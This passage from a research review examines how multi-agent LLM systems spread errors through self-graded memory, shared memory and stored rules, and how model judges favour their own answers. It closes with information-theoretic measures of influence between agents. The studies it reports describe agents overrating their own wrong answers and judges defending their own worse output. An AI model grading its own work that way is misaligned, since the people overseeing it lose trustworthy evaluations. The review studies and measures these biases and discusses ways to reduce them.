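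E[b | U = 0] > 0 and Cov(b, n | U = 0) > 0.

The first condition means that the agent overrates its wrong answers. The second means that it reuses the most overrated of them most often. On factual questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 graded 31% of its wrong answers as right, GPT-5.4 41%, and GPT-5.4-mini 54%.

To see how overrating affects reuse, suppose a memory has R right records and W wrong ones, and the harness picks a record with score Q with probability proportional to e^(Q/T). A smaller T means a stronger preference for high scores. With honest grades of 1 and 0, the wrong records' share of retrieval is

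W / (W + R e^(1/T)).

If every wrong record has a score of b instead of 0, the share becomes

W e^(b/T) / (W e^(b/T) + R e^(1/T)).

The growth factor is the second share divided by the first. It never exceeds e^(b/T) and comes close to that limit when wrong records are rare. With 90 right records, 10 wrong ones, T = 0.5 and b = 0.5, the wrong records' share rises from 1.5% to 3.9%, a factor of 2.65, which is just under the limit of e, or 2.72.

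Many systems retrieve records by similarity and ignore their scores. A high score then doesn't make a wrong record appear more often, but the agent may still trust the record more if it can see the score. If τ(Q) is the weight the agent gives to a record with score Q, a wrong record scored b instead of 0 has τ(b)/τ(0) times as much influence.

Both factors compare two fixed memories. To describe growth over time, Asadolahi and colleagues use a second model, in which p is the share of wrong records among those the agent trusts. The agent's error rate on new tasks is e = e₀ + κp, where e₀ is its error rate with a clean memory and κ measures how much wrong records raise it. If the agent accepts a share ℓ of its wrong answers and a share s of its right ones, the wrong share of newly accepted records is

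eℓ / [eℓ + (1 − e)s].

They estimated these values for an agent that answered questions by writing database queries: e₀ = 0.32, κ = 0.38, ℓ = 0.76 and s = 0.90. With a clean memory, 28% of the answers it accepted would be wrong. Once 28% of the records in memory are wrong, the error rate rises to 43%, and 39% of accepted answers are wrong. Repeating the calculation until the result settles gives 45%, close to the 42% they observed. The estimate of κ comes from a correlation, which could arise because hard questions cause both bad retrieval and new errors. However, the correlation also held among questions of similar difficulty.

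The agent still did slightly better with self-graded memory than with none, answering 54.0% of 1,534 questions correctly instead of 52.4%. Accuracy rose to 56.9% when the harness lowered the scores of suspicious records, such as queries that failed or returned nothing.

### Why a second grader may repeat the error

An obvious remedy is to have another model check the grades. Suppose the harness moves each stored score a fraction α of the way towards a second grade, whose own error is ν. The remaining error is

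(1 − α)b + αν.

If the second grader makes the same mistake as the first, then ν = b, and the remaining error is b whatever α is. A second grade is therefore useful only if it correlates with the truth and its errors differ from those of the first. Asadolahi and colleagues call this the *Error-Independence Assumption*. They tested several second checks on 300 answers that Claude Haiku 4.5 had stored and graded. Before any correction, the stored scores correlated with the truth at 0.22.

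| Second check | Correlation with the truth | Correlation of its errors with the original errors | Stored scores' correlation with the truth afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Average of three GPT-5.4 models | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Check against retrieved evidence | 0.76 | 0.05 | 0.81 |

A check that used outside evidence worked. A stronger grader from another company helped only a little, and averaging three graders didn't remove the mistakes they shared.

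The correlations between errors probably overstate how much the graders share blind spots. Both errors are calculated by subtracting the same truth value, so even if one grader guessed at random, its errors would tend to correlate somewhat with the other's. The GPT graders may have failed partly because they were inaccurate on these questions.

### Mistakes that return in new rules

Some agents also turn their records into general rules. Suppose an agent stores the rule "to count the zeros at the end of a factorial, count the multiples of five". It applies the rule to 60! and records 12, but the right answer is 14. If nothing marks that answer as wrong, the agent may later summarize its records as "divide by five and round down". Deleting the first rule would leave the second, along with the faulty records, which could lead to a third.

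*More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) calls this *error reproduction*. The paper compares agents that stored their rules with agents that wrote new guidance for each task from past records and then discarded it. After ten rounds, Llama-4-Scout completed 54.7% of household tasks when it discarded its guidance and 26.7% when it stored its rules. In three other comparisons, discarding the guidance raised the success rate by 3 to 12 percentage points.

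These results favour temporary rules, but they don't show that errors passed from one rule to the next. To test for this, Wang and colleagues traced each rule's ancestry and flagged rules whose use was associated with lower success. In most of the six settings, rules with a flagged ancestor were more likely to be flagged themselves, by up to 55 points. Difficult tasks could also explain this, because they would make both the old rule and the new one look bad.

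Keeping rules can also help when they are correct. On 30 tasks that involved operating apps, correct rules raised Qwen3-Coder-Next's success rate from 23% to 40%. Incorrect rules lowered it from 23% to 20%, a difference of about one task.

A mistake can persist even when an agent's memory has no separate records or rules. *KEEPER* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) examined an agent that kept one running summary and rewrote it at each step. False claims stayed in the summary through these rewrites, even after the agent had observed evidence against them. The study followed only one run, so how often this happens is unknown.

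### Does falling contamination mean a safe store?

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, found that checking whether the share of false records is falling can mislead developers. They started with ten records about an invented company, nine of which gave a wrong figure. At each of 150 steps, the harness picked eight records at random, a model answered a question about the figure, and the harness saved the answer without ever deleting a record.

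At the start, four of the five models wrote the wrong figure at a lower rate than its share of the records in the store, so their answers should, on average, have reduced that share. Yet between 68% and 82% of these models' runs ended with a mostly false store. Runs tended to end with either fairly few false records or almost all false records, with few in between.

An average does not show this split. If 70% of stores end up 99% false and the other 30% end up 10% false, average contamination falls from 90% to about 72%, even though most stores got worse.

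Two runs of Gemma 3 27B diverged early, even though seven of the first eight records the model read in each run were wrong. In one run, it wrote the true figure first, went on to do so in 148 of 150 steps, and finished with a store that was 7% false. In the other, it wrote the wrong figure first, never gave the true one, and finished with a store that was 99% false. The runs used different figures, so chance may not be the only reason they diverged.

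Chen and colleagues then added 15 verified records at different times, with 15 runs for each timing. The store ended up mostly false in 20% of runs when these records came first, 33% when they were spread out and 40% when they came last, compared with 47% without them. The results ranked in the same order in a larger test.

Tests that use invented facts overstate the risk for familiar ones. When every retrieved record was wrong, models always repeated the error for invented facts. For the capitals of real places, they repeated it 71% of the time for the capitals they knew least and 41% for those they knew best. The risk also depends on how the harness retrieves records. When only one of the first ten records was wrong, 53% of runs ended mostly false if the harness picked records at random, compared with 3% if it ranked them by similarity.

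### Checking before writing or tracking sources

One defence is to check a claim before saving it. In *ConsistencyGate* (Zhang and Li, 2026), a model rates how well the source text supports a proposed record five times, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the harness saves the record only if the average is at least 0.7. When half of the proposed records were false, the false share of saved records fell to 1.2% on short synthetic texts, but only to 34.1% and 36.7% on two sets of real conversations. The 34.1% comes from saving 15 of 50 false records and 29 of 50 true ones, so the check also rejected 21 true records.

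In the tests on real conversations, the memory already contained the correct facts, so the check had a reliable basis for comparison. If the memory is mostly false, checking against it can preserve errors. Chen and colleagues tested a simpler gate that favoured the majority answer, and it left every model's store about 99% false because it accepted the common error and rejected corrections.

Checking whether a new record is supported also can't detect when the agent is only restating a stored note. The note does support the restatement, so the new record should pass.

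Li and colleagues propose addressing this problem by tracking sources. Their method gives all records with a common ancestor a single place in the prompt and excludes them once a verified correction replaces them. The model must also prefer verified evidence. Across histories with and without restatements, the method raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 82.5% to 92.0% and Kimi K2.6's from 78.2% to 91.6%.

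Most of that gain depended on having the correct answer available. Limiting each family of records to one place and excluding outdated records cut the use of old answers from 10.6% to 1.2%, but accuracy fell to 63.7%. Giving the model the verified answer raised accuracy to 91.2%. When the correction was missing or unreliable, the full repair lowered accuracy from 37.8% to 21.2%. The benchmark also supplied each record's ancestry, which a real harness would have to log from the start.

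Source tracking can therefore reduce five records to one, but it can't establish whether that one is true. Chen and colleagues similarly found that source labels improved outcomes only when the labels were related to truth.

### When several agents share the memory

Most of this evidence comes from agents working alone, but restatements can crowd out a correction no matter who writes them. Sharing memory also makes the repetition harder to recognise. If one agent saves the note about Firm X and four peers read it and save their own versions, the memory contains five records by five authors, which a reader may mistake for independent findings. Grouping the records by author won't reveal the repetition, so the harness has to track what each agent had read before it wrote. Imel and colleagues found that models give more weight to facts with more agents' names attached, which suggests that this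 confusion would affect their answers.

In *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026), whether a claim entered shared memory depended more on the form of its second source than on whether the claim was true, even when the second source was a perfect copy. *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively* (2026) found that nearly all the agents tested were prone to collective false memories of checkable facts.

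In *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026), honest agents sometimes kept passing on false evidence after the agent that introduced it had left the group. Adding agents without first-hand evidence made the group less certain of the false answer but did not lead it to the right one. The paper recommends separating first-hand evidence from repeated reports and checking whether sources are independent.

Shared memory can also pass an evaluator's faulty grades on to other agents. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, describes work in which an evaluator's bias was stored with shared records of past tasks and affected agents that later read those records. If an agent withdraws a note from such a memory, every copy that other agents derived from it must also be deleted, but studies of shared memory rarely test whether this happens.

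## Do model judges favour their own work?

Language models often assign the grades that agents store with their memories, and often choose which of several answers a group keeps. The judge may run on the same model as one of the agents that wrote the answers. If it favours that agent's answer, the group will discard good work by peers and keep text that the judge's own model would have produced anyway.

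*Self-preference* is a model judge's tendency to rate its own output above equally good output from others. Output counts as the judge's own if the same model produced it. The judge usually sees unlabelled answers in a fresh prompt, with no record of having written any of them. Self-preference therefore doesn't require *self-recognition*, a model's ability to tell its own output from others'. A judge might simply give higher ratings to the style it writes in.

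### What a win rate leaves out

Suppose a judge picks its own answer over a rival's 70% of the time, and independent grading finds its answer better 65% of the time. Answer quality then leaves only 5 percentage points unexplained, so the 70% figure alone would overstate the judge's bias.

Those 5 points are a net figure. Suppose the judge picks its own answer in 90% of the cases where that answer is better. This accounts for 0.65 × 0.9, or 58.5 of the 70 points. The other 11.5 must come from the 35% of cases where the rival's answer is better, so the judge picks its own worse answer in about a third of them. It also rejects its own better answer in 6.5% of all cases, and subtracting this from the 11.5 leaves the 5 points.

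The same verdicts can suggest a small bias or a large one, depending on how the bias is measured. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared GPT-4's verdicts with people's on 2,238 pairs that included one of GPT-4's own answers. People chose GPT-4's answer in 87.6% of the pairs and GPT-4 chose it in 89.9%, a gap of only 2.3 points. But GPT-4 agreed with people in 94.5% of the pairs where they chose its answer, and in only 42.5% of the pairs where they chose the other one. The paper measures bias as the difference between these two rates, 0.52. This probably overstates the problem, because some of the 278 pairs where people chose the other answer must have been close calls.

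### Recognition, familiarity or better answers?

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, proposed that judges favour their own text because they recognise it. GPT-4 could tell its own news summaries from those of people and two other models with 73.5% accuracy. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, accuracy rose above 90%, and self-preference increased as recognition improved. Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that this correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference. GPT-4 also very rarely identified a summary as its own when it saw only one at a time.

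Wataoka and colleagues offer the simpler explanation that judges favour familiar text. They measured familiarity by *perplexity*, which is low when a text is predictable to the model. A text's perplexity is 4 if the model gives every token a probability of 1/4, and close to 1 if every token gets a probability close to 1. A model's own output tends to have low perplexity because the model wrote it by choosing likely tokens.

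In four of the six open models that Wataoka and colleagues tested as judges, low perplexity (a measure of how familiar a text is to the model) raised the judge's ratings more than it raised people's. At similar perplexity, these four rated their own answers and other models' answers much alike. Such a judge would therefore also favour a closely related model that writes in a similar style. The researchers could not calculate perplexity for GPT-4, however, so they don't know whether familiarity explains its bias, which was the largest they found.

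Judges may also prefer their own answers because those answers are right. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested this on mathematics, general knowledge and programming questions with checkable answers. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of the same seven models. In mathematics pairs with exactly one right answer, Qwen2.5-72B's own answer was right 96.6% of the time when the model preferred it.

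But when Qwen's answer was wrong and its rival's was right, Qwen still chose its own 86% of the time. Both figures can be true because Qwen was rarely the one that was wrong. Across the 11 judges, stronger models made fewer mistakes but were more likely to choose their own answer when it was wrong, especially in mathematics and general knowledge.

### Equally bad answers from another model

A judge may defend its own wrong answer because it couldn't solve the problem, not because it favours itself. It may then also be unable to see that someone else's solution is wrong. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, while keeping the rival answer the same.

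On general knowledge questions, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 62.0% of being the better one, compared with 42.7% for other models' wrong answers. The difference, 19.3 points, is self-preference. Across 37,448 comparisons with 16 judges, only 10.4% of the self-preference measured by earlier methods exceeded the baseline set by the judges' ratings of other models' wrong answers.

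The remainder was mostly in larger models. Llama-3.3-70B kept 23.3 of its original 65.4 points on general knowledge, while Llama-3.2-3B ended below zero. Roytburg and colleagues also repeated the 2024 news summary test. GPT-4 was 18 to 23 points less likely to choose its own worse summaries than other models' worse ones, so its apparent self-preference reversed. GPT-5 decided which summaries were worse, and this test covered only 163 of them.

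The baseline could mislead if other models' wrong answers were easier to spot, so the researchers ran a version in which the replacement had to give the same wrong answer as the judge. The results were similar but less precise.

This baseline also changes how to read an earlier finding about model size. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) used the majority verdict of three other models as a *gold judgement* of quality and subtracted it from the judge's own verdict. Qwen2.5-72B gave itself a win rate of 52.3% against Llama-3.1-70B, but the gold judges gave it 54.5%, so it underrated its own work by 2.2 points. The 14-billion-parameter version overrated its own work by 2.1 points, and the 0.5-billion version by 41.7.

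Some researchers concluded that larger models have less self-preference. But Roytburg and colleagues found that a 0.5-billion-parameter model chose its own worse answers 49.8% of the time and other models' worse answers 50.0% of the time, so it was practically choosing at random. A judge that chooses at random picks its own answer half the time, however bad the answer is, so a weak model will seem to overrate itself even if it has no bias.

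In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared answers of nearly equal quality. Two models outside the test scored every answer from 0 to 10, and two answers could be paired if their scores differed by at most 0.25. Each judge saw every pair in both orders. The researchers counted how often it chose its own answer both times, then subtracted how often it chose an arbitrarily designated answer both times when neither was its own.

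Eight of 20 models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no clear bias. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer 74.1% of the time against a baseline of 43.4%, a bias of +30.7 points. The bias was +22.6 points for DeepSeek-V3.2 and +18.1 for Gemma-3-12B. At the other extreme, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own answer 19.3% of the time against a baseline of 42.2%, a bias of −22.9 points. The bias for Llama-3.3-70B was −15.1 points.

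The subtraction corrects for judges that change their verdict with the order of the answers, but it doesn't show how other judges rate the same answers. If every judge prefers LongCat's writing style, LongCat will seem to favour itself.

### When eight models rank the same answers

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison with recent models. Eight models answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and each then ranked all eight unlabelled answers to every question. It measured bias as the difference between the rank an answer received from its own model and its average rank from the other seven. Because all the judges ranked the same answer, its quality cancels out.

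| Judge | Average rank of its own answers | Their average rank from the other judges | Bias in places | Rival answers it ranked below its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | +2.94 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.6 | +2.22 | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | +1.24 | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | +0.97 | 99.4% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | +0.73 | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | +0.68 | 56.8% |
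| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | +0.65 | 59.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | +0.32 | 18.8% |

All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. The raw win rate in the last column makes Claude Opus 5 look the most biased, but the other judges also ranked its answers near the top. It could rank itself only about one place higher than they did, and it did so by nearly that much. Qwen3.8-27B lost most of its comparisons and still slightly overrated itself.

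Scores can also mislead about whether a judge favours its own work. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale than the other judges did, yet it ranked them above almost all others. This can happen when a judge is strict with every answer but stricter with those from other models.

The bias was about the same when Ansari and colleagues removed the scoring criteria. It was roughly half as large, at 0.53 to 0.62 places, when the models ranked simulated consultations with patients. Doctors had not finished reviewing the answers, so the study compared each judge's rankings with those of seven other models rather than with medical accuracy. A judge whose rankings differ from the other seven could, in principle, be right.

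Other comparisons found little or no preference of this kind. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which five older models chose between a description written by a person and one written by one of the same five models. The models strongly preferred model-written text in general. All five chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77 to 95% of the time, whereas people chose them 36% of the time. But a model was only 1.9 percentage points more likely, on average, to choose a description if it had written it itself (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6).

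*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed writing style from the test by having ten models each choose sets of 20 story elements from the same 200 ready-made sentences. All ten models then scored the sets. Kimi K2.6 scored its own sets 1.09 points higher than others' on a seven-point scale, but most other judges also rated Kimi's sets highly. Once the researchers adjusted for the quality of the sets and the strictness of the judges, the average self-preference was 0.003 points.

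That average excludes two judges that barely distinguished between sets. At least 81% of their ratings on every criterion fell on just two neighbouring scores. An analysis of all ten judges also found no significant self-preference on average, but individual judges varied widely. A simple classifier correctly identified which model had chosen a set in about half of cases, compared with 10% by chance, so the models' choices were distinctive even though the sets contained none of their own writing.

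The type of task may explain part of the disagreement. Product descriptions by different models present the same facts, whereas answers to a medical question can recommend different things. A judge that ranks its own medical answer first may therefore prefer the advice as well as the style. The criteria used in safety tests may leave less room for either preference. *CAREBench* (2026), a benchmark of risks to children, found no strong tendency for frontier judges to report fewer failures for models from their own family.

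### When the judge knows whose work it is

All of these comparisons hid the author from the judge. In a second test, Chae and colleagues described each set to the judge as either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", regardless of who had chosen it. All ten judges gave higher scores when told the selection was their own.

| Average score out of 7 | Label: judge's own | Label: another model's |
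|---|---|---|
| Really the judge's own | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Really another model's | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label changed the score by about 0.4 points, and the real author made almost no difference. The real author should make little difference here, because the researchers had paired sets that the judge scored about equally when it saw no label. The effect of the label, however, can't come from quality or style.

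Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, found a similar preference for a model's own name. They asked models to assign one of two model names to each word in a list of good and bad words. In the public chat services, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 favoured their own name in 87 to 98% of choices. For GPT-4o accessed through the developer interface, the figure was 51 to 53%, close to chance. A likely reason is that only the chat service has built-in instructions that include the model's name.

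Lehr and colleagues then told GPT-4o which model it was. It favoured GPT over Gemini in 94% of its choices when told it was ChatGPT, but in only 0.2% when told it was Gemini. Models even favoured the name of an invented model, Kingo, when told the name was theirs. The preference evidently follows the identity given in the prompt. This effect can't explain why a judge favours its own unlabelled answers, but it could affect a judge whose instructions name the model it runs on.

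Real names did not have this effect in the medical test. When Ansari and colleagues showed which model had written each answer, the average bias fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places, possibly because some judges couldn't identify their own name, which a "your own" label doesn't require. Hiding authors' names therefore does little to prevent self-preference, because most of the bias was there without them. Hiding a "yours" label matters more, and an agent that reviews its work within the same conversation always sees one.

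### What rewording removes

If a judge favours its own style, changing that style should reduce the bias. Mahbub and Feng (2025) tested this in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, using multiple-choice questions about long stories and articles. Each judge compared its own answer and reasoning with a rival's, and the researchers replaced two words in the judge's reasoning with synonyms. They looked at cases where the judge's answer was wrong and the rival's was right.

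| Judge | Chose the right answer, original wording | After two synonyms |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 26.8% | 33.5% |
| Kimi-K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 28.3% | 31.4% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% | 63.9% |

Swapping two words measurably reduced the judges' preference for their own wrong answers, but three of the four judges still chose them about two-thirds of the time. The swap lowered these judges' ability to recognise their own answers by only one to three points, so it isn't clear that weaker recognition explains the reduction. People who compared the original and altered answers saw no difference in quality.

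Mahbub and Feng then had the judge rewrite the rival's answer in its own words, so that both answers had the same style. They expected self-preference to fall further, but it rose, apparently because the judge now chose the answer it agreed with. Style still mattered in another test, where stronger judges were more willing to accept the rival's correct option when it came with reasoning they had written themselves.

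Rewording cannot remove a judge's agreement with its own answer, because the judge must use its own beliefs to decide which answer is right. This may be why rewording works better on open-ended requests, where two different answers can both be good. In *Beyond the Surface*, a third model reworded both answers in the same lively style, and the gap between the judge's verdict and the gold judgement fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points for Llama-3.1-8B and from 3.3 to 1.4 for Llama-3.1-70B.

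Changing how the judge works gives mixed results. Yang and colleagues had judges pick the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority choice. This reduced the bias by 31.5% on average among the models with the largest biases. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that judges defended their own wrong answers less when they reasoned at length first. Roytburg and colleagues, using the stricter baseline, found no consistent benefit, and self-preference seemed to increase in Qwen models.

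A developer can avoid the problem more directly by not letting a model judge its own answers, or by using judges from several developers. Neither step removes preferences or mistakes that all the judges share.

### Do authors resist corrections?

Judging a finished answer is different from deciding whether to change it. Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, tested whether models reject good corrections to their own drafts. They used writing tasks with rules that a program can check, such as using only capital letters or including a certain word. When a draft broke a rule, they looked for a small edit that fixed the problem without breaking another rule, and used the program to confirm the fix.

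The model that wrote the draft then accepted or rejected the edit in the same conversation, where the draft appeared as its own turn. A model from a different family, without access to that conversation, also accepted or rejected the same edit to the same draft. Neither model was told that a program had approved the edit.

Across 85 drafts, the models that wrote them rejected 15.3% of these verified fixes, and fresh models rejected 20.4%. The gap was −5.1 percentage points (95% interval −12.9 to +2.7), so the models that wrote the drafts were no more reluctant than fresh models to accept a correction.

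This result is harder to interpret because the fresh models varied much more than the authors. Authors from all four families rejected between 13.7% and 17.5% of the fixes, while the fresh models rejected between 8.8% and 43.6%.

| Author | Drafts | Author rejected | Fresh model rejected | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 34 | 13.7% | 8.8% | +4.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 19 | 17.5% | 15.8% | +1.8 |
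| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 19 | 15.8% | 29.8% | −14.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13 | 15.4% | 43.6% | −28.2 |

The negative average therefore comes largely from strict outside judges, and it could hide some reluctance among models to correct their own drafts. A better test would have every other model judge each draft. Guey and Bougault also used small or older models, because the strongest ones break these rules too rarely to produce enough drafts that need correcting.

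When authors did reject a fix, a model classified 38 of their 39 stated reasons as objections to the fix itself and one as a preference for the original. In one case, the edit added a required name to a limerick but spoiled its rhyme scheme. The checking program tests only the listed rules, so some of these objections may have been justified.

This is compatible with Tsui's finding that models often fail to correct errors in their own turn. Tsui's models had to notice the error unprompted, whereas the models here only had to decide on a repair that someone else had already found. Choosing between two complete answers is harder in another way, because a judge may have to accept that its whole approach was wrong. The evidence of self-preference is strongest for this kind of choice.

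## How can information flow between agents be measured?

Most of the studies described so far counted how often agents changed their answers, or which answer a judge chose. Information theory offers a more general approach, which is to measure how well one agent's output predicts another's. This requires only a log of what the agents wrote, so researchers can use it where they can't run an experiment. But one agent's output can predict another's even if the two never communicate, and the simpler measures don't distinguish this from communication.

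### Mutual information

A *bit* is the amount of information in the result of one fair coin toss. *Mutual information* is the number of bits that one variable, X, provides about another, Y:

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) × log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) × p(y))].

The sum covers every pair of values, and p(x, y) is the probability that the pair occurs. If X and Y are independent, p(x, y) equals p(x) × p(y), so every logarithm is zero and the total is zero.

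Two agents' outputs can have positive mutual information even if the agents never communicate. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and privately tells two agents the result, and both agents write it down in every round. Both write "heads" with probability 0.5, whereas two independent agents that each wrote "heads" half the time would both do so with probability 0.25. The same goes for "tails", so the mutual information is log₂(0.5/0.25), or 1 bit.

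The coin could stand for anything the agents share, such as a document or a prior. Comparing one agent's output with the other's output from the previous round doesn't solve the problem, because it still gives 1 bit in this example.

### Transfer entropy

*Transfer entropy* also takes the receiving agent's own output into account:

TE(X → Y) = I(Y next; X now | Y now).

Transfer entropy from a peer X to an agent Y is the amount by which X's current output improves a prediction of Y's next output that already uses Y's current output. In the coin example, Y's current output reveals what Y will write next, so the transfer entropy is zero, as it should be.

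Transfer entropy fails to measure influence when a hidden source reaches one agent before the other. Suppose a document contains a list of random bits. Each round, agent X copies the next bit, and agent Y copies the same bit one round later. X's current output then perfectly predicts Y's next output, and Y's current output doesn't help predict it. The transfer entropy from X to Y is therefore 1 bit, even though Y would have written the same bits without X.

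Transfer entropy can also miss real influence. If a peer writes B in every round, its output never varies and can't improve any prediction. The transfer entropy is therefore zero, even if every other agent follows that peer. Pang and Wang (2025), in *Quantifying Influence and Information Transfer in a Modified Vicsek Model*, found a milder version of this problem in simulated flocks, where they could set how strongly each member followed the others. With that strength held constant, transfer entropy rose when the leaders moved more randomly and fell when the followers did. They argue that researchers should not equate transfer entropy with influence, because it describes observed behaviour and not its causes.

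### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

Suppose an agent gives a yes-or-no answer, a reviewer replies "keep" or "change", and the agent follows the reply. If the answer and the reply are independent and each is equally likely to go either way, neither alone predicts the agent's next answer, but together they determine it completely. Y next (the next answer) is the *exclusive or* (XOR) of X now (the reply) and Y now (the current answer).

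The transfer entropy is 1 bit, although X provides no information about Y next without Y's current answer. *Partial information decomposition* describes such cases by splitting what two sources reveal about a target into four parts. *Unique* information comes from only one of the sources, which gives one part for each. *Redundant* information is available from either source, and *synergistic* information only from both together. With X now and Y now as the sources and Y next as the target,

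total information = unique to X + unique to Y + redundant + synergistic

I(X now; Y next) = unique to X + redundant

TE(X → Y) = unique to X + synergistic.

In the reviewer example, the whole bit of information is synergistic. If the reviewer had instead named the right answer and the agent had always adopted it, the whole bit would be unique to X.

Ordinary mutual information gives only three equations for the decomposition's four parts, so researchers have to add a definition of one part. Riedl and Rosas (2026) note in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* that some of the properties people want from such a definition are incompatible, and that no proposed definition is best for every purpose.

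The definition of redundancy can change the result completely. Suppose an agent's next output contains two independent bits, one copied from a peer and one from its own earlier text. Most people would say that each source provides one unique bit. A common definition sets redundancy to the smaller of the two sources' mutual information with the output, which is 1 bit here. That leaves no unique information and 1 bit of synergy, even though the agent only copied two unrelated bits.

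### A guessing game without messages

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, used the decomposition to test whether a group of agents behaves as more than a collection of individuals. Ten GPT-4.1 agents each proposed a whole number, and the sum had to match a hidden target. The agents exchanged no messages and did not know the size of the group. After each round they learned only whether the sum was too high or too low. Agents that all reason alike do badly, because ten identical guesses add up to a multiple of ten and cannot reach a target such as 253.

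Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions. In the plain condition, agents received only the rules. In the persona condition, each agent also had a character with a name, an occupation and a personality. In the third condition, agents had personas and were also told to think about what the others might do and how their own actions might affect the group.

One of the measures compares the group with its members. If V is the group's error (its sum minus the target) and X₁ to X₁₀ are the individual guesses, the score is

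S = I(V now; V next) − [I(X₁ now; V next) + … + I(X₁₀ now; V next)].

A positive score means that the group's current error predicts its next error better than the individual guesses do, even when their separate contributions are added up. The score is biased against groups whose members act alike, because if all ten guesses carry the same information, the formula subtracts it ten times.

Estimates from short games tend to be too high, so Riedl compared them with estimates from scrambled versions of the same data. One version shuffled which agent made which guess, to test whether stable differences between agents mattered. The other shifted each agent's sequence of guesses in time, which preserved the agent's habits but broke its alignment with the rest of the group.

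Riedl also measures the synergy between pairs of agents, using both agents' next guesses as the target, and the second comparison is particularly important for this measure. Two unconnected agents that each repeat their own last choice would get 1 bit of synergy under the definition Riedl used, as did the agent that copied two unrelated facts. Shifting their sequences in time leaves this false synergy in place, so the comparison can correct for it.

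The corrected group score was above zero in all three conditions, but the evidence was strongest in the plain condition (p ≈ 10⁻¹⁶) and weakest among agents told to think about the others (p = 0.02). Only about 3.5% of groups gave a significant result on their own, fewer than the 5% expected by chance, so the evidence for synergy depends on combining many groups.

The instruction to think about others had a clearer effect on how well three agents' combined current guesses predicted the group's next error. Their predictive power was indistinguishable from zero in the plain and persona conditions but clearly positive with the instruction (p ≈ 10⁻¹⁴). The three guesses predicted the error no better than the best pair among them, so the agents had become more closely aligned without forming more complex combinations. With the instruction, more groups also had members that differed consistently,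 for example by always guessing low.

However, the three conditions did not differ significantly in how often groups found the target. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, though groups with both tended to do better. The agents could affect one another only through the words "too high" and "too low", which all ten received at once. The experiment shows that a prompt can change how agents coordinate, but high synergy in a log is not evidence that one agent learned from another's text.

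### Measuring flow in text

A guess can be coded as high or low, but there are far too many possible sentences to count how often each follows another. Goodall, Luppi and Mediano (2026), in *Information Dynamics of Language Communication*, use a language model to estimate the probabilities instead. Their *semantic transfer entropy* is

STE(X → Y) = average of [log₂ p(Y's reply | full conversation) − log₂ p(Y's reply | conversation without X's text)].

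If the model gives each token of a reply a probability of 1/4 when it can use X's text and 1/8 when it can't, the result is 1 bit per token. To withhold X's text, Goodall and colleagues block the model's *attention* to X's messages while it processes Y's reply. Attention is the mechanism through which the model uses earlier tokens. They don't delete the text because that would also change how the model processes the messages that came after it.

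In 300 conversations in which one person tried to persuade another to give to charity, information flow from persuader to listener averaged 1.70 bits per token, compared with 0.05 in the other direction. But a high value doesn't mean good communication. In 133 counselling sessions, the flow from therapist to client averaged 1.62 bits per token in the low-quality sessions and 0.76 in the high-quality ones. Goodall and colleagues suggest that poor therapists steer the conversation instead of following the client's lead as good ones do.

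They also applied the decomposition to student essays, using two premises as the sources and the claim they supported as the target. The redundant part averaged 0.63 bits per token, compared with 0.12 for randomly paired premises and claims. The average contribution of each premise fell from 0.73 bits per token for claims with two premises to 0.48 for claims with four. Extra messages in a debate may likewise contribute less if their arguments overlap.

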